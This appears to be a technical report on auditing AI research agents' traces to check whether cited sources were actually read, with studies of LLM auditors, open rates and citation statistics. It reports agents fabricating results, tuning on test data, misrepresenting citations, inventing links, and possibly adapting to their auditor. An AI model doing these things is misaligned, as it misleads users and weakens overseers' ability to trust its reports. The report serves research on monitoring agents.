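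"Could have come from" can apply to several sources, and the auditor should list them all. For the 4.2-point effect, an entry might read "could have come from the abstract; also in a review that the agent opened". If the auditor has altered the abstract and seen the agent's reported figure change in repeated runs, the entry should include that result.

An auditor should label a claim "undetermined" if it depends on search results the vendor has encrypted and no other text in the log supports it. The same label applies when the auditor can't settle whether a vague passage supports a specific claim. If a claim gives a dropout rate of 31% and the abstract reads only "some participants withdrew", the abstract supports the dropout but not the figure, so the auditor should split the claim and label each part separately.

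## Using language models to audit whole traces

A program can do much of the bookkeeping in an access audit, such as matching addresses and putting events in order. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, tested how far fixed rules can go without a model to judge meaning. They gave an agent 540 questions, each with one arXiv paper as its answer. They used the papers' identifiers to record "exposure", when the right paper appeared in a list of search results, and "inspection", when the agent sent a query to search inside that paper. With keyword searches, the right paper appeared in the results for 476 questions, but the agent tried to look inside it for only 191.

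Two auditors who apply these rules will always get the same labels. But a call counts as an inspection even if it failed, and a successful call returned at most three extracts of up to 1,800 characters each. The label therefore shows only that the agent tried to read part of a paper, not what it received. Counting calls doesn't help much either. When Li and Zhao made the agent look inside a paper before it could search again or answer, it made 27.4% more inspection calls, but the number of questions on which it looked inside the right paper rose only from 191 to 199.

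Rules work less well on a finished report. A sentence may mention "an earlier trial" without a link, and the agent may have opened that trial's page hundreds of steps before. Checking the sentence requires working out which page it refers to and reading the text that came back, which people can do only slowly. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators checked 20 traces with about 155 actions and 286 claims each, and each pass through the set took 25 to 50 hours. Several groups have therefore tried giving the whole trace to a language model.

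### How RIDAR reads a trace

Siow, Xin and colleagues (*RIDAR*, 2026) built a system to audit agents that carry out entire research projects, from the first idea to the written paper. RIDAR looks for research integrity violations, which are behaviors that make research look sounder than it is. Its taxonomy has 14 types, including inventing results, tuning a method on test data and citing a source for something it doesn't support.

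RIDAR uses two models from different developers, because models tend to favor their own output. The Analyzer, which runs on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, proposes violations. The Verifier, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, checks them. An audit has six steps:

1. The software divides the trace into segments, and the Analyzer reads them in order, including long tool outputs.
2. After each segment, the Analyzer writes a summary and adds to a ledger of the task's goals, its constraints and the results so far, with line numbers.
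3. The Analyzer answers 22 questions about the experiments, plans, claims and uses of sources in the segment. For each verdict, it names the record it compared and explains what the comparison showed.
4. After the last segment, the Analyzer investigates anything unresolved and sends each suspected violation to the Verifier.
5. The Verifier looks up the evidence for itself. It may reject a proposal because the records don't show the behavior, for example, or because the agent later corrected it. It splits an accepted proposal into separate acts and gives each one a type.
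6. The Verifier then reads the whole trace to look for violations that the Analyzer missed. The Analyzer confirms or rejects each one, and the two can repeat this step up to three times.

The output is a list of findings, each of which has the form

v = (b, k, E)

where *b* describes the behavior, *k* is its type and *E* is a set of line ranges in the trace that contain the evidence.

Software with fixed rules connects the two models. It ends an audit only after the Analyzer has processed every segment, answered every question and submitted every suspected violation. It also checks that the line ranges are valid and that numbers in quoted evidence match the trace exactly. The number check catches figures the auditing model made up, but it can't show that the quoted passage is relevant.

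The Analyzer has to go through the agent's reports sentence by sentence. It makes one entry for each source named in each sentence, heading, list item or caption. The result is close to the list of claims and links that an access audit starts from.

### The question about reading

Four of the 22 questions are about sources. They cover formal citations as well as informal mentions of papers, web pages, code and datasets:

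- **X1:** whether the source exists and has the stated authors, title, venue, year and identifier.
- **X2:** whether the source supports what the agent attributes to it, and is as authoritative and independent as the agent presents it.
- **X3:** "Was the source itself read, or only a snippet or abstract?"
- **X4:** whether the agent's report credits the source's contribution correctly.

X2 is mainly a support check, and X3 is a one-question access audit. To answer them, the Analyzer copies the source's own words from the trace and records their line number. It leaves both fields empty if the trace never shows the source. An auditor could use these entries as draft access labels.

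However, X3 is coarser than the access levels because it groups snippets with abstracts. Its wording also doesn't cover a page that a tool cut off partway, or an extract that another model selected. The ledger has no table of the sources the agent opened, so the Analyzer has to find the earlier fetches again for each citation. Because access is cumulative, a table with one row per source and the text each fetch returned would make X3 easier to answer.

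If the answer to X3 is "only the abstract", the citation may still be acceptable under the taxonomy. Three of its types could apply to a cited paper:

| Type | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|
| Novelty verification evasion | Claiming to be first, only or novel without a search aimed at that claim, or without reading the closest earlier work found |
| Citation fabrication | Citing a paper that doesn't exist, giving wrong bibliographic details, or leaving a placeholder as if it were a real citation |
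| Citation misrepresentation | Citing a real source for something it doesn't support, or presenting it as more authoritative or independent than it is |

Of the three types, only novelty verification evasion depends on how much the agent read, and under its definition "a search snippet or abstract is not reading it". For the other two, the violation is in the bibliographic details or in what the agent attributes to the source.

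The agent that saw only the abstract of the melatonin trial correctly reported that 31% of participants dropped out. The paper exists and contains the figure, so X1 and X2 raise no problem. The answer to X3 is that the agent had only the abstract, but neither citation type fits. If, after reading only this abstract, the agent had instead proposed its own trial and called it the first to measure dropout, its failure to read more would be novelty verification evasion.

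Drawing the line here is defensible for a study of research integrity, since people also cite papers from their abstracts, and a correct citation doesn't mislead anyone about the paper's content. But a count of RIDAR's violations will leave out many citations that an access audit would flag.

The line may be less firm in practice than the definitions suggest. The Analyzer has to submit every answer it marks as a violation, and it is instructed to use the type with the closest mechanism if a behavior fits the general definition of a violation. An unread source could therefore be classified under another type. For example, if a report described a full-text review that the agent never carried out, the Analyzer could reasonably choose "result fabrication", which covers work that a report presents as done but that is missing from the trace.

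### How closely model auditors agree with people

To test RIDAR, Siow and colleagues collected 60 traces averaging 796.6 steps. Half came from tasks in which the agent tries to improve a score, and half from complete research projects in computer science. Seventeen researchers read the traces, described each violation they found and marked the lines that showed it. Each complete project was based on a published paper, and the annotator who had submitted that paper labeled the trace.

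Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched RIDAR's findings to the human labels, counting a match only when both pointed to the same underlying fact or action. RIDAR's precision, the share of its findings that matched a human label, was 87.1%. Its recall, the share of human labels that it found, was 83.3%. Its F1 score was 85.2%.

The score falls to 72.5% if the finding and the human label must also have the same type. One reason is that RIDAR sometimes reports one finding where annotators recorded two. In one trace, the agent tested models on figure captions that another model had written with access to the correct answers, and then described the test as objective. Annotators recorded a misuse of test data and a misleading description, but RIDAR combined them into one finding and labelled it only as misuse of test data. This weakness would matter for X3, because one sentence can both cite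 an unread source and give a wrong number.

Siow and colleagues also removed each model in turn, but only from a version with a weaker Verifier:

| Analyzer | Verifier | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | None | 59.2% |
| None | GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% |

Without the Analyzer, recall was only 23.2%, so a single model's search for omissions can't replace the slow, segment-by-segment reading. But that reading isn't enough on its own, since its findings covered 38.9% of the human labels in the full system. The Verifier's search for omissions found more than half of the violations that RIDAR caught, raising coverage to 83.3% while lowering precision from 93.2% to 87.1%.

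That search uses the taxonomy as its checklist. An unread source that supports no claim of novelty isn't on the list, so if the Analyzer misses it the first time, the Verifier is unlikely to look for it. RIDAR may well be worse at answering X3 than its overall recall suggests.

The human labels have limits too. Someone reading an 800-step trace will miss things, and a model's correct finding counts as a false alarm if no annotator recorded it. One annotator labeled each complete project, and the study's authors reviewed the labels.

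Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, tested a similar auditor with several annotators per trace. They ran agents on 100 research tasks, producing 800 traces that averaged 92.3 steps. Three experts labeled 50 of the traces against a list of 45 failure patterns. In the fifth and final round, the experts' agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They had revised the list between rounds, so their agreement on new traces might be lower.

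Fei and colleagues compared two ways of auditing with a model. The simpler one gave Claude Opus 5 the transcript in a single call. In the other, an auditing agent could search the logs, code, data and reports, and had to cite a log line, file name, code identifier or exact number for every problem it reported. A program rejected analyses that skipped a stage of the research or gave too little evidence, and the agent had to rewrite them.

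| Method | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Single call with the transcript | 66.7% | 0.53 |
| Auditing agent with all the files | 83.0% | 0.75 |

The second method gave the model both more material and a stricter procedure, so the comparison doesn't show which helped more. The scores also can't be compared directly with RIDAR's, because Fei and colleagues checked whether the auditor and the experts agreed that a pattern occurred somewhere in a trace, which is easier than finding each instance.

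### What the 300-trace survey counted

Siow and colleagues then ran RIDAR on 300 new traces from six combinations of agent software and model. RIDAR reported 3,964 violations, with at least one in 299 of the traces. Of the 180 traces from complete research projects, 137 (76.1%) had at least one violation of the two citation types.

This figure is the percentage of traces in which the auditor flagged at least one fabrication or misrepresentation, with no correction for the auditor's own mistakes. A trace counts if the agent gave one wrong publication year, but not if it cited 40 papers correctly from their abstracts, so the figure doesn't measure the share of agents that cite papers they haven't read. It also doesn't measure how many of a report's citations were faulty.

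Siow and colleagues give no count for novelty verification evasion, the type that depends on reading, though it appears in their charts of findings per trace and of the share of traces affected. They give totals for only two types: 1,541 findings of scientific reporting manipulation, which means misdescribing work the agent did, and 741 of contribution inflation, which means overstating a result or hiding an important limitation. The other 12 types, including novelty verification evasion, account for the remaining 1,682 findings.

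Even an exact count of novelty verification evasion wouldn't answer X3, because an agent can commit it by failing to search or by failing to read, and the total includes both. The type also excludes every unread source unrelated to a novelty claim. The F1 of 85.2% doesn't answer X3 either, because it covers all 14 types and most of the violations have nothing to do with reading. RIDAR's published results therefore give neither an accuracy for X3 nor a rate at which agents cite sources they haven't read.

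A second version of RIDAR monitors an agent while it works and sends it feedback. Across 60 pairs of runs, the average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4, with some of the largest reductions in the two citation types. Feedback could be especially useful for access problems, since an agent told that it has seen only an abstract can still open the paper, but the study didn't measure this. The study also used RIDAR to count the violations in both sets of runs, so part of the reduction may come from agents adapting to that particular auditor.

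### Testing auditors on claims with known errors

Instead of collecting human labels, researchers can insert errors so that they know the right answers in advance. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) did this in *DiscoveryAgent* with a system that analyzes scientific data and saves a checkpoint after every query. Separate audit agents can examine the saved record. In the read-only setting, an audit agent can read and search files and run shell commands, but it has no tools for editing files or fetching web pages.

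Read-only access without web pages suits an access audit well, because an auditor that can download a paper may confuse what the paper contains with what the agent saw. RIDAR's models can search the web, which they need for X1 and sometimes for X2, but they should answer X3 from the trace alone.

Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each of three reports on classifying variable stars, one from DiscoveryAgent and one from each of two other systems. They corrupted 25 claims in each set and repeated this with five different selections. The eight kinds of corruption included changed numbers, inflated effect sizes, misstated methods and missing limitations. The auditor labeled every claim "supported", "misrepresented" or "uncertain", and a program scored the answers by claim number, so no model had to judge them.

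With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the F1 score for DiscoveryAgent was 0.965 with the trace and 0.268 with only the report. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would score 0.667, so without the trace the model must have missed most of the corrupted claims. This is strong evidence that an auditor needs the trace to find this kind of error.

The score is high partly because half of the claims in the test were false. Suppose an auditor catches 24 of every 25 false claims and flags one of every 25 true ones. In this test, 96% of its warnings would be right, but that would fall to about 56% if only one claim in 20 were false.

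Auditors missed some errors whose evidence was spread across the trace. For one of the other systems, a coding agent, the original report included a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. The corrupted version left out this warning, and all three auditors missed the omission. The evidence was scattered across separate experiments. For the third system, Kosmos, only three of six auditors noticed that a coverage figure had been changed from 44.3% to 58.7%, because the summary they consulted only pointed to another file with the true value. An access auditor faces the same difficulty when the text of one paper is spread over several fetches.

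All the corruptions concerned the systems' own data analyses, and none involved a claim about how much of a paper an agent had read. DiscoveryAgent's record may not be ideal for checking such claims either, because its literature tools return a short answer or a report with a list of sources. An auditor who had only those reports would see second-hand notes rather than the papers' text.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour each to find errors in a paper that DiscoveryAgent had written about proteins. The paper contained 36 inserted errors. Four reviewers had the paper and its code but no AI tools. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent. Reviewers in the first group found an average of 0.25 inserted errors, and those in the second found 3.5, which is still only about a tenth of the total. The study is small, and the second group had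 both more evidence and a model to search it.

### What a benchmark of access labels would need

None of these tests compared a model's access labels with human ones. A benchmark that did so would need people to label each claim and source separately, because labels for whole traces, like those of Fei and colleagues, would not show which citation the auditor got wrong. At least two annotators should record how much of the source the agent saw and whether that text could account for the claim. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, annotators needed 10 to 20 seconds for each action or claim and reached a kappa of 0.83 before they discussed their disagreements. At that speed, one person could label 286 claims in each of 60 traces in about 48 to 95 hours. Access labels would probably take longer, because the annotator has to check every earlier event involving the source.

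The benchmark would also need the complete text that each tool returned. The agent's software should save this text, since an agent's own account of what it read may be wrong. Li and Zhao kept only excerpts of some returned text, which was enough to record exposure and inspection but not to reconstruct everything the model had read. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) also warns that people could exploit an auditor's published weaknesses, for example by fabricating results consistently. The test traces should include failed fetches, shortened pages and duplicate copies of papers, because simple rules fail on these cases.

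Finally, the results should include a confusion table, which shows how often the auditor mistook each level for another. Here is an invented example with 200 claims:

| Human label | Auditor: snippet or less | Auditor: abstract | Auditor: part of the body | Auditor: full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet or less | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstract | 4 | 40 | 4 | 12 |
| Part of the body | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
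| Full text | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The auditor labels 159 claims correctly, or about 80%. But only 18 of its 42 "full text" labels (43%) are correct, because it often mistakes an abstract page or a shortened article for the whole paper. The same auditor would be right 91% of the time if the benchmark used only the two answers in X3 and counted part of the body as reading.

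## How often reports cite sources the agent never opened

Counting the links an agent opened is much easier than labeling whether each claim came from full text, abstract, snippet or title. Calculating the open rate, the share of cited links that the agent fetched during the run, requires only a list of citations and a record of page requests.

### Open rates by system

Singha Roy and colleagues measured the open rate for six systems on four sets of questions, which they selected by hand so that a good answer would need several documents. ResearcherBench supplied 65 questions about AI research, ScholarQA-CS2 supplied 25 written by experts, DeepResearch Bench II supplied 18 and ResearchRubrics supplied 17. The last column of this table adds up the four sets:

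| System | ResearcherBench | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEST | 73.8% (217 of 294) | 64.9% (63 of 97) | 30.5% (36 of 118) | 29.4% (25 of 85) | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.7% (169 of 611) | 30.0% (88 of 293) | 16.1% (68 of 422) | 28.2% (70 of 248) | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.2% (95 of 496) | 13.3% (34 of 256) | 9.3% (27 of 291) | 8.9% (17 of 190) | 14.0% |
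| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.3% (34 of 1,458) | 3.5% (19 of 536) | 1.1% (8 of 750) | 1.1% (6 of 559) | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.9% (12 of 1,277) | 2.3% (13 of 561) | 1.3% (10 of 751) | 0.2% (1 of 471) | 1.2% |
| DR Tulu | 0.5% (5 of 1,082) | 0% (0 of 445) | 0% (0 of 303) | 0% (0 of 290) | 0.2% |

Only QUEST opened more than half of the links it cited, and only on the first two sets. For both QUEST and Luna, the open rate on ResearchRubrics was less than half the rate on ResearcherBench. A system's open rate on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

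An average can also hide large differences between reports. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened no cited page in 45 of its 65 reports. The 95 links it did open were all in the other 20 reports, nearly five per report. Luna cited fewer than eight links per report on average, so if those 20 reports cited a typical number, it opened more than half of their links. Few of its reports would then have had an open rate near 19%. For the links it didn't open, Luna had only search snippets, whose median length of 585 characters is shorter than most abstracts.

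Sonnet 5 opened at least one cited page in 21 of its 65 reports, about as many as Luna. But it opened fewer than two pages in each of those reports, and its average report cited about 22 links.

### Which rows are comparable

The researchers counted opened links differently for different systems because the systems' logs record different things. The two OpenAI models can be compared with each other because they used the same search tool and the researchers counted their links the same way. Sol opened a larger share of links than Luna on all four sets. The two Claude models can also be compared with each other. Sonnet 5 had the higher rate on three sets, but both models opened so few pages that the difference on any single set means little.

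Comparisons between the two companies are less reliable because the Claude rates leave out anything the models read in encrypted search results. Sonnet 5 fetched a smaller share of its cited pages than Luna opened, but it may have seen as much of their content through those results.

Citing more links from search results without opening more pages also lowers the share of cited sources that an agent has opened. On ResearcherBench, Sonnet 5 cited almost three times as many links as Luna. This does not explain the whole gap in their rates, since Sonnet 5 also opened fewer cited pages in total (34 compared with 95).

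QUEST's rate of 73.8% includes any failed visits, and successful visits returned only another model's extract. The rate is therefore an upper limit on how often QUEST received text from opening a cited page, and would be a serious overestimate of how often it had the full text.

DR Tulu opens almost none of the sources it cites, largely because of its design. Each search result it receives has an identifier, and its system prompt, printed in *DR Tulu* (2025), the paper that introduced this open research agent, includes an instruction to support claims by citing these identifiers. The agent can therefore cite a passage as soon as a search returns it, and has little reason to open the page. It used its browsing tool only five times across all four sets of questions.

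One of DR Tulu's search tools retrieves snippets from scientific papers. A snippet from the methods or results section may give the agent exactly the sentence it needs without opening the paper, while a snippet from the abstract may give it less than a person would see on the paper's public page. The open rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor has to read the returned snippets to tell them apart.

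To find out how much of the difference between systems comes from the models, researchers would need to give several models the same tools. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of vague questions, ran GPT-5.4 in the same software as DR Tulu, with the same tools for searching the web, searching scientific papers and browsing pages. It measured the share of retrieved documents that the agent cited and the share of cited documents that supported their claims, but not how often the agent opened the sources it cited.

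### Links from memory and invented links

Most links that an agent cites without opening come from its search results. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* examined 171,264 conversations that 613 users donated, and also put 1,000 of those users' first messages to models through their developers' interfaces. The researchers attributed a cited link to the model's memory if it was missing from the search results:

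| System | Cited links | Missing from the search results |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, donated conversations | 168,510 | 8,930 (5.3%) |
| Claude, donated conversations | 5,668 | 259 (4.6%) |
| Grok, donated conversations | 1,950 | 7 (0.4%) |
| DeepSeek, donated conversations | 7,610 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-chat, test messages | 534 | 8 (1.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, test messages | 6,790 | 0 |
| Grok-4.3, test messages | 4,406 | 42 (1.0%) |

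The researchers call this attribution approximate, because nobody can inspect what a model remembers. A user may also have pasted a link into the conversation. This could help explain why Claude's rate was 4.6% in real conversations but zero in the test, which used only each conversation's first message. The answers were much shorter than research reports, averaging one to eight links, so the rates may differ for longer work.

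Agents may draw a larger share of their claims than of their links from memory. The researchers split the answers into single statements and compared them with the text of the cited and retrieved pages. At least 15–20% of the statements had no support in those pages. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% had support only in search results that the answer did not cite. The unsupported statements probably include some whose source the researchers could not download, so the 15–20% figure is not an exact measure of how many came from memory.

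Invented links are a small part of the problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found the highest rate in Google's 2025 agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which invented 13.3% of its 11,309 links. OpenAI's deep research agent, also from 2025, invented 3.5%. The more recent study of donated conversations used the same categories and found that only 1–2% of links were invented, although it tested different products on different questions.

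For these rates, the researchers counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. Gaps in the archive can therefore raise the rates, because a dead link to a real page that was never saved counts as invented. The researchers, however, describe their rates as lower limits because the archive's coverage is incomplete.

### Did not open, or could not open

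An agent may leave a source unopened because it never tried, or because a paywall or a block on automated visitors stopped it. The open rate combines these cases. With a complete trace, an auditor can separate them:

open rate = share of cited links the agent tried to open × share of those attempts that succeeded

Failed fetches alone would not explain the Claude figures. Seo and colleagues could not download 41.7% of the addresses in their study. If Sonnet 5's fetches failed that often, its open rate of 2.3% on ResearcherBench would mean it tried to open about 4% of the links it cited. For Luna, the same calculation gives about a third. The real failure rates may differ, but they would have to be far higher to account for most of the unopened links.

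Access has a larger effect when an agent is trying to reach every article on a subject. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, using a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that can bring severe storms to western Europe. The review found 102 articles that use the phrase. The researchers asked OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two coding agents that can use a browser on the user's own computer, to find as many such articles as they could and give evidence that the phrase appeared in each one.

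Each agent ran the task once with the browser's cookies cleared and once after a researcher had logged in to a university library:

| Agent | Articles found before login | Articles found after login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |

Most of the gain came from Wiley journals, where Codex went from 21 to 53 of 62 articles and Claude Code from 12 to 53. Each agent ran only once in each condition, so the study does not show how much the totals vary between runs, but gains of 40 and 64 articles are unlikely to be due to chance.

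The agents also met barriers other than paywalls. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its site blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles before login, while Codex, which the site did not block, found eight. Google Scholar interrupted Codex with a CAPTCHA and stopped Claude Code after 15 results. Wiley offers the text of older articles in the journal *Weather* only as scanned images, so a text search cannot find the phrase in them.

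These results measure how many articles the agents found, not the share they opened. The login also gave the agents access to Web of Science, a subscription database, so part of the gain may come from better searching. But that database indexes only titles, abstracts and keywords, and it returned 11 results for the phrase, compared with 183 from Google Scholar. Access to the articles themselves probably mattered more.

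An auditor can test whether paywalls keep an agent from opening the papers it cites by running it on the same questions with and without a library login. If the agent opens many more of its cited papers with the login, lack of access was a large part of the problem. If the rate barely changes, the agent is relying on search results even when it has access, and a subscription will not help much. In both conditions, the auditor should record failed attempts separately from papers the agent never tried to open, because an agent that meets several login pages may stop trying.

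### How often people cite what they have not opened

People also cite sources they haven't opened, but there is little good evidence on how often. A person's browsing record is the closest match to an agent's trace. In *What Do Digital Traces Predict?*, Konca and Mehler (2026) used software to log the pages that students at German universities opened while searching the web and writing answers to questions such as whether cell-phone towers are a health risk.

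Of the sources the students named, 76% matched a recorded visit to a page with text the researchers could analyze. Another 15% came from sessions in which the software recorded no visits. Excluding those sessions raises the share to about 89% (76 ÷ 85). The share of named sources that students opened may be higher still, because the researchers excluded pages that were not in German or had fewer than 50 words.

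This figure is far above the rate at which most research agents open their sources. But it is a by-product of a study about predicting students' scores, and the tasks were smaller than a research report. A page visit also doesn't show that a student read the page.

Scientists writing papers would be a better comparison, but they usually leave no public record of which sources they opened. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury tried to work around this by studying misprints in citations of a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. The paper had about 4,300 citations. According to a citation database, 196 of them had a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

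Simkin and Roychowdhury reasoned that scientists who repeated a misprint had copied it from another paper's reference list. Let *T* be the total number of misprinted citations and *D* the number of different misprints. Then *T* − *D* citers repeated someone else's misprint. If the other *D* citers had all consulted the original,

share who consulted the original ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 23%

This is too generous if some scientists made a new misprint while copying. The researchers therefore built a model in which each new citer consults the original with probability *R* and otherwise copies an existing reference. In either case, the citer makes a new misprint with probability *M*. With *N* as the number of citations, the model gives

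R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D) ≈ 22%

The first citation was probably free of misprints, and a further correction for this lowers the estimate to 17%. The paper concludes that only about 20% of citers read the original. It defines a reader loosely, as someone who at least consulted the original or another trusted source when compiling the reference list.

Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, extended the method to 12 well-known papers and got estimates from 11% to 58%. They also allowed for scientists who find a paper directly instead of through someone else's references, which matters more for papers with few citations. This adjustment raised the average to about 33% for a large set of papers from the journal *Physical Review D*.

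Critics objected to both the data and the reasoning. In a mailing-list message titled, like the original paper, *Read before you cite!*, Stegmann (2002) checked five articles that the database listed with the most common misprint. Three had cited the physics paper correctly, so the database had introduced the mistake in those cases. Simkin and Roychowdhury later checked 88 misprinted citations and found that 16 (18%) were correct in the articles themselves. This error rate is lower than Stegmann's five articles suggested, but still considerable.

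Some repeated misprints come from scientists copying their own earlier references. In *Dissemination network of referencing errors*, Liang and Zhong list shared authorship as one of three ways such errors spread. When Simkin and Roychowdhury allowed for this self-copying, their simple estimate for the physics paper rose from 23% to 29%.

The most serious objection is that a scientist who copies a reference may still have read the paper. *Sloppy Science*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), points out that people often read a paper one day and look up its details elsewhere on another. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, made the same argument. His *A mathematical theory of citing* (2007), another mailing-list message, adds that the index can merge different versions of a reference, which makes copying look more common than it is.

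Simkin and Roychowdhury consider it natural to assume that people who copied a reference had not read the paper, but concede that they cannot strictly prove it. Other experts have given higher estimates of the share of citing authors who read the papers they cite. One, a physicist who had studied citation statistics, put it at 50%, according to ORI (2003), a newsletter from the US Office of Research Integrity.

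The misprint method also needs famous papers, because others have too few misprints to analyze, and famous papers may not be representative. *Why (almost) Everything We Know About Citations is Wrong* reports preliminary results from a survey of thousands of authors, who knew the content of their references less well when those references were famous.

The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many scientists had read the paper, and better evidence that many had copied the reference from someone else, though the database errors make the exact share uncertain. The figure also covers reading at any time, whereas an agent's open rate covers a single run. If a scientist read a paper years ago and cites it from memory, a browsing record from the week of writing would show the paper as unopened.

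### Why an open rate says little about particular claims

An open rate counts links, and a report may attach one claim to one link and ten to another. The rate therefore doesn't measure the share of claims about methods, effect sizes or caveats that an agent wrote without the full text. Suppose an agent opens one paper in full and takes ten results from it, then cites three unopened papers once each for their topics. Its open rate is 25%, but it had the full text for ten of its 13 claims.

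The open rate can also overstate how much an agent has read. An agent that opens only the abstract page of every paper it cites has an open rate of 100% but has read none of the papers in full.

No published study appears to have directly measured the share of claims that cite sources the agent never opened. The open rates from Singha Roy and colleagues are the closest available evidence, but the researchers did not collect the information about each claim needed to convert those rates into a rate for claims.

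### Estimating the share

An auditor with complete traces can estimate this share from a sample:

1. Choose the system and the questions, and save every run in full.
2. Draw a random sample of reports. In each one, list the claims that cite a research paper and sort them into methods, effect sizes, caveats and other claims.
3. Sample claims of each of the first three types.
4. Label the access needed and the access reached for each claim.
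5. Count the claims for which the agent lacked the text it needed.
6. Calculate the share for each type, with an interval that allows for similarities between claims in the same report.

Hirsch and colleagues used a model to decide whether each sentence in their sample needed a citation, and discarded those that did not. An access audit should do the same, because headings and linking sentences would otherwise dilute the result.

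Sampling by type matters because caveats are probably much rarer than statements of results, and a simple random sample might contain only a handful. If the auditor takes the same number of claims from every report, long reports will have too little influence on the total. To correct this, let *N_r* be the number of claims of one type in report *r*, and *p_r* the share of sampled claims in that report that lacked the text they needed. The overall share for that type is then

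Σ N_r p_r / Σ N_r

The result covers only claims the agent wrote. If an agent leaves out a limitation because it never saw the discussion section, there is no claim to sample.

The choice of denominator can change the result a great deal. In an invented sample of 400 claims, the log omits some of the text for 60, so the auditor can label only 340. The agent had less than the full text for 272 of these. Of the 340 claims, 220 needed the body of the paper, and the agent lacked the relevant passage for 88 of them. No other labelled claims lacked the text they needed, so the 88 are 26% of all labelled claims but 40% of those that needed the body.

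| Question | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How often did the agent write a claim without the full text? | 272 / 340 | 80% |
| How often did it lack the text that the claim needed? | 88 / 340 | 26% |
| When a claim needed the body, how often did the agent lack the relevant passage? | 88 / 220 | 40% |

All three shares are correct, but they measure different things. The 80% includes many claims that the agent could properly take from an abstract. The 26% is the most useful figure for knowing how often to expect the problem. The 40% is better for comparing agents, because agents may differ in how many of their claims need the body of a paper.

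The auditor should also report how much the 60 unlabeled claims could change the overall share. It would be 22% (88 of 400) if the agent had the necessary text for all of them, and 37% (148 of 400) if it had the text for none. This range could be too wide to be useful for a vendor that hides much of the returned text.

### Allowing for claims from the same report

Claims from one report are not independent, so an interval that treats them as separate observations will be too narrow. An agent that opens no pages, for example, will lack the full text for every claim in its report. This may have happened in many of Luna's reports.

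The usual correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1) ρ

where *m* is the number of sampled claims per report and *ρ* measures how alike those claims are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. Suppose an auditor takes five claims from each of 60 reports and finds that 30% lacked the text they needed. Treating the 300 claims as independent gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If *ρ* is 0.4, the variance is 2.6 times as large, and the margin grows to about 8 points. Reading more reports would reduce it more effectively than taking more claims from the same ones.

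When reports contain different numbers of claims, a bootstrap is simpler. It estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The auditor draws 60 reports at random from the 60 in the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the share using all the sampled claims in the chosen reports. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Konca and Mehler used this method but resampled students, because some had completed two tasks.

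### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

If a language model labels the claims, it will flag some by mistake and miss others. People can check a sample of its labels to measure its precision and recall. Multiplying the number of flags by the precision gives the number of correct flags. Dividing this by the recall adds an estimate of the cases the auditor missed:

true count = flagged count × precision ÷ recall

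In an invented audit of 1,000 claims, a model flags 240 for which the agent lacked the text it needed. People find that its precision is 80% and its recall is 60%. The estimate is

240 × 0.80 ÷ 0.60 = 320

The corrected share is therefore 32%, compared with 24% before the correction. The calculation has several assumptions:

- The human labels are right.
- The auditor is as accurate on the whole audit as it was on the sample that people checked, which should contain similar reports, tools and types of claim.
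- The problem is about equally common in the checked sample and the whole audit, because precision depends on how common it is.
- The 1,000 claims all belong in the denominator. If a model also decided which claims to include, those decisions need their own check.

Real data from Al Kalbani and colleagues show why the third assumption matters. In another part of their study, Claude Code read all 102 articles and classified 52 as substantial discussions of the Spanish plume. These included all 18 articles that really were substantial, so its precision was 35% and its recall was 100%. The formula gives the correct count, 52 × 0.35 ÷ 1.00 ≈ 18, but this only checks the arithmetic because the precision came from the same articles.

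If another 102 articles included 60 substantial ones and Claude Code made mistakes at the same rate as before, it would flag all 60, along with 17 of the 42 others. Multiplying those 77 flags by the old precision of 0.35 gives about 27, less than half the true number. Claude Code would judge each kind of article as accurately as before, but a larger share of its flags would be right because more of the articles were substantial.

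A different formula avoids this problem by using the false alarm rate, which is the share of negative cases that the auditor wrongly flags:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

In the original test, Claude Code wrongly flagged 34 of 84 articles, or 40.5%. For the new set, the calculation is (75.5% − 40.5%) ÷ (100% − 40.5%) ≈ 59%, which matches the correct count of 60 articles out of 102. The formula assumes that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same, and its results are unstable when the two are close.

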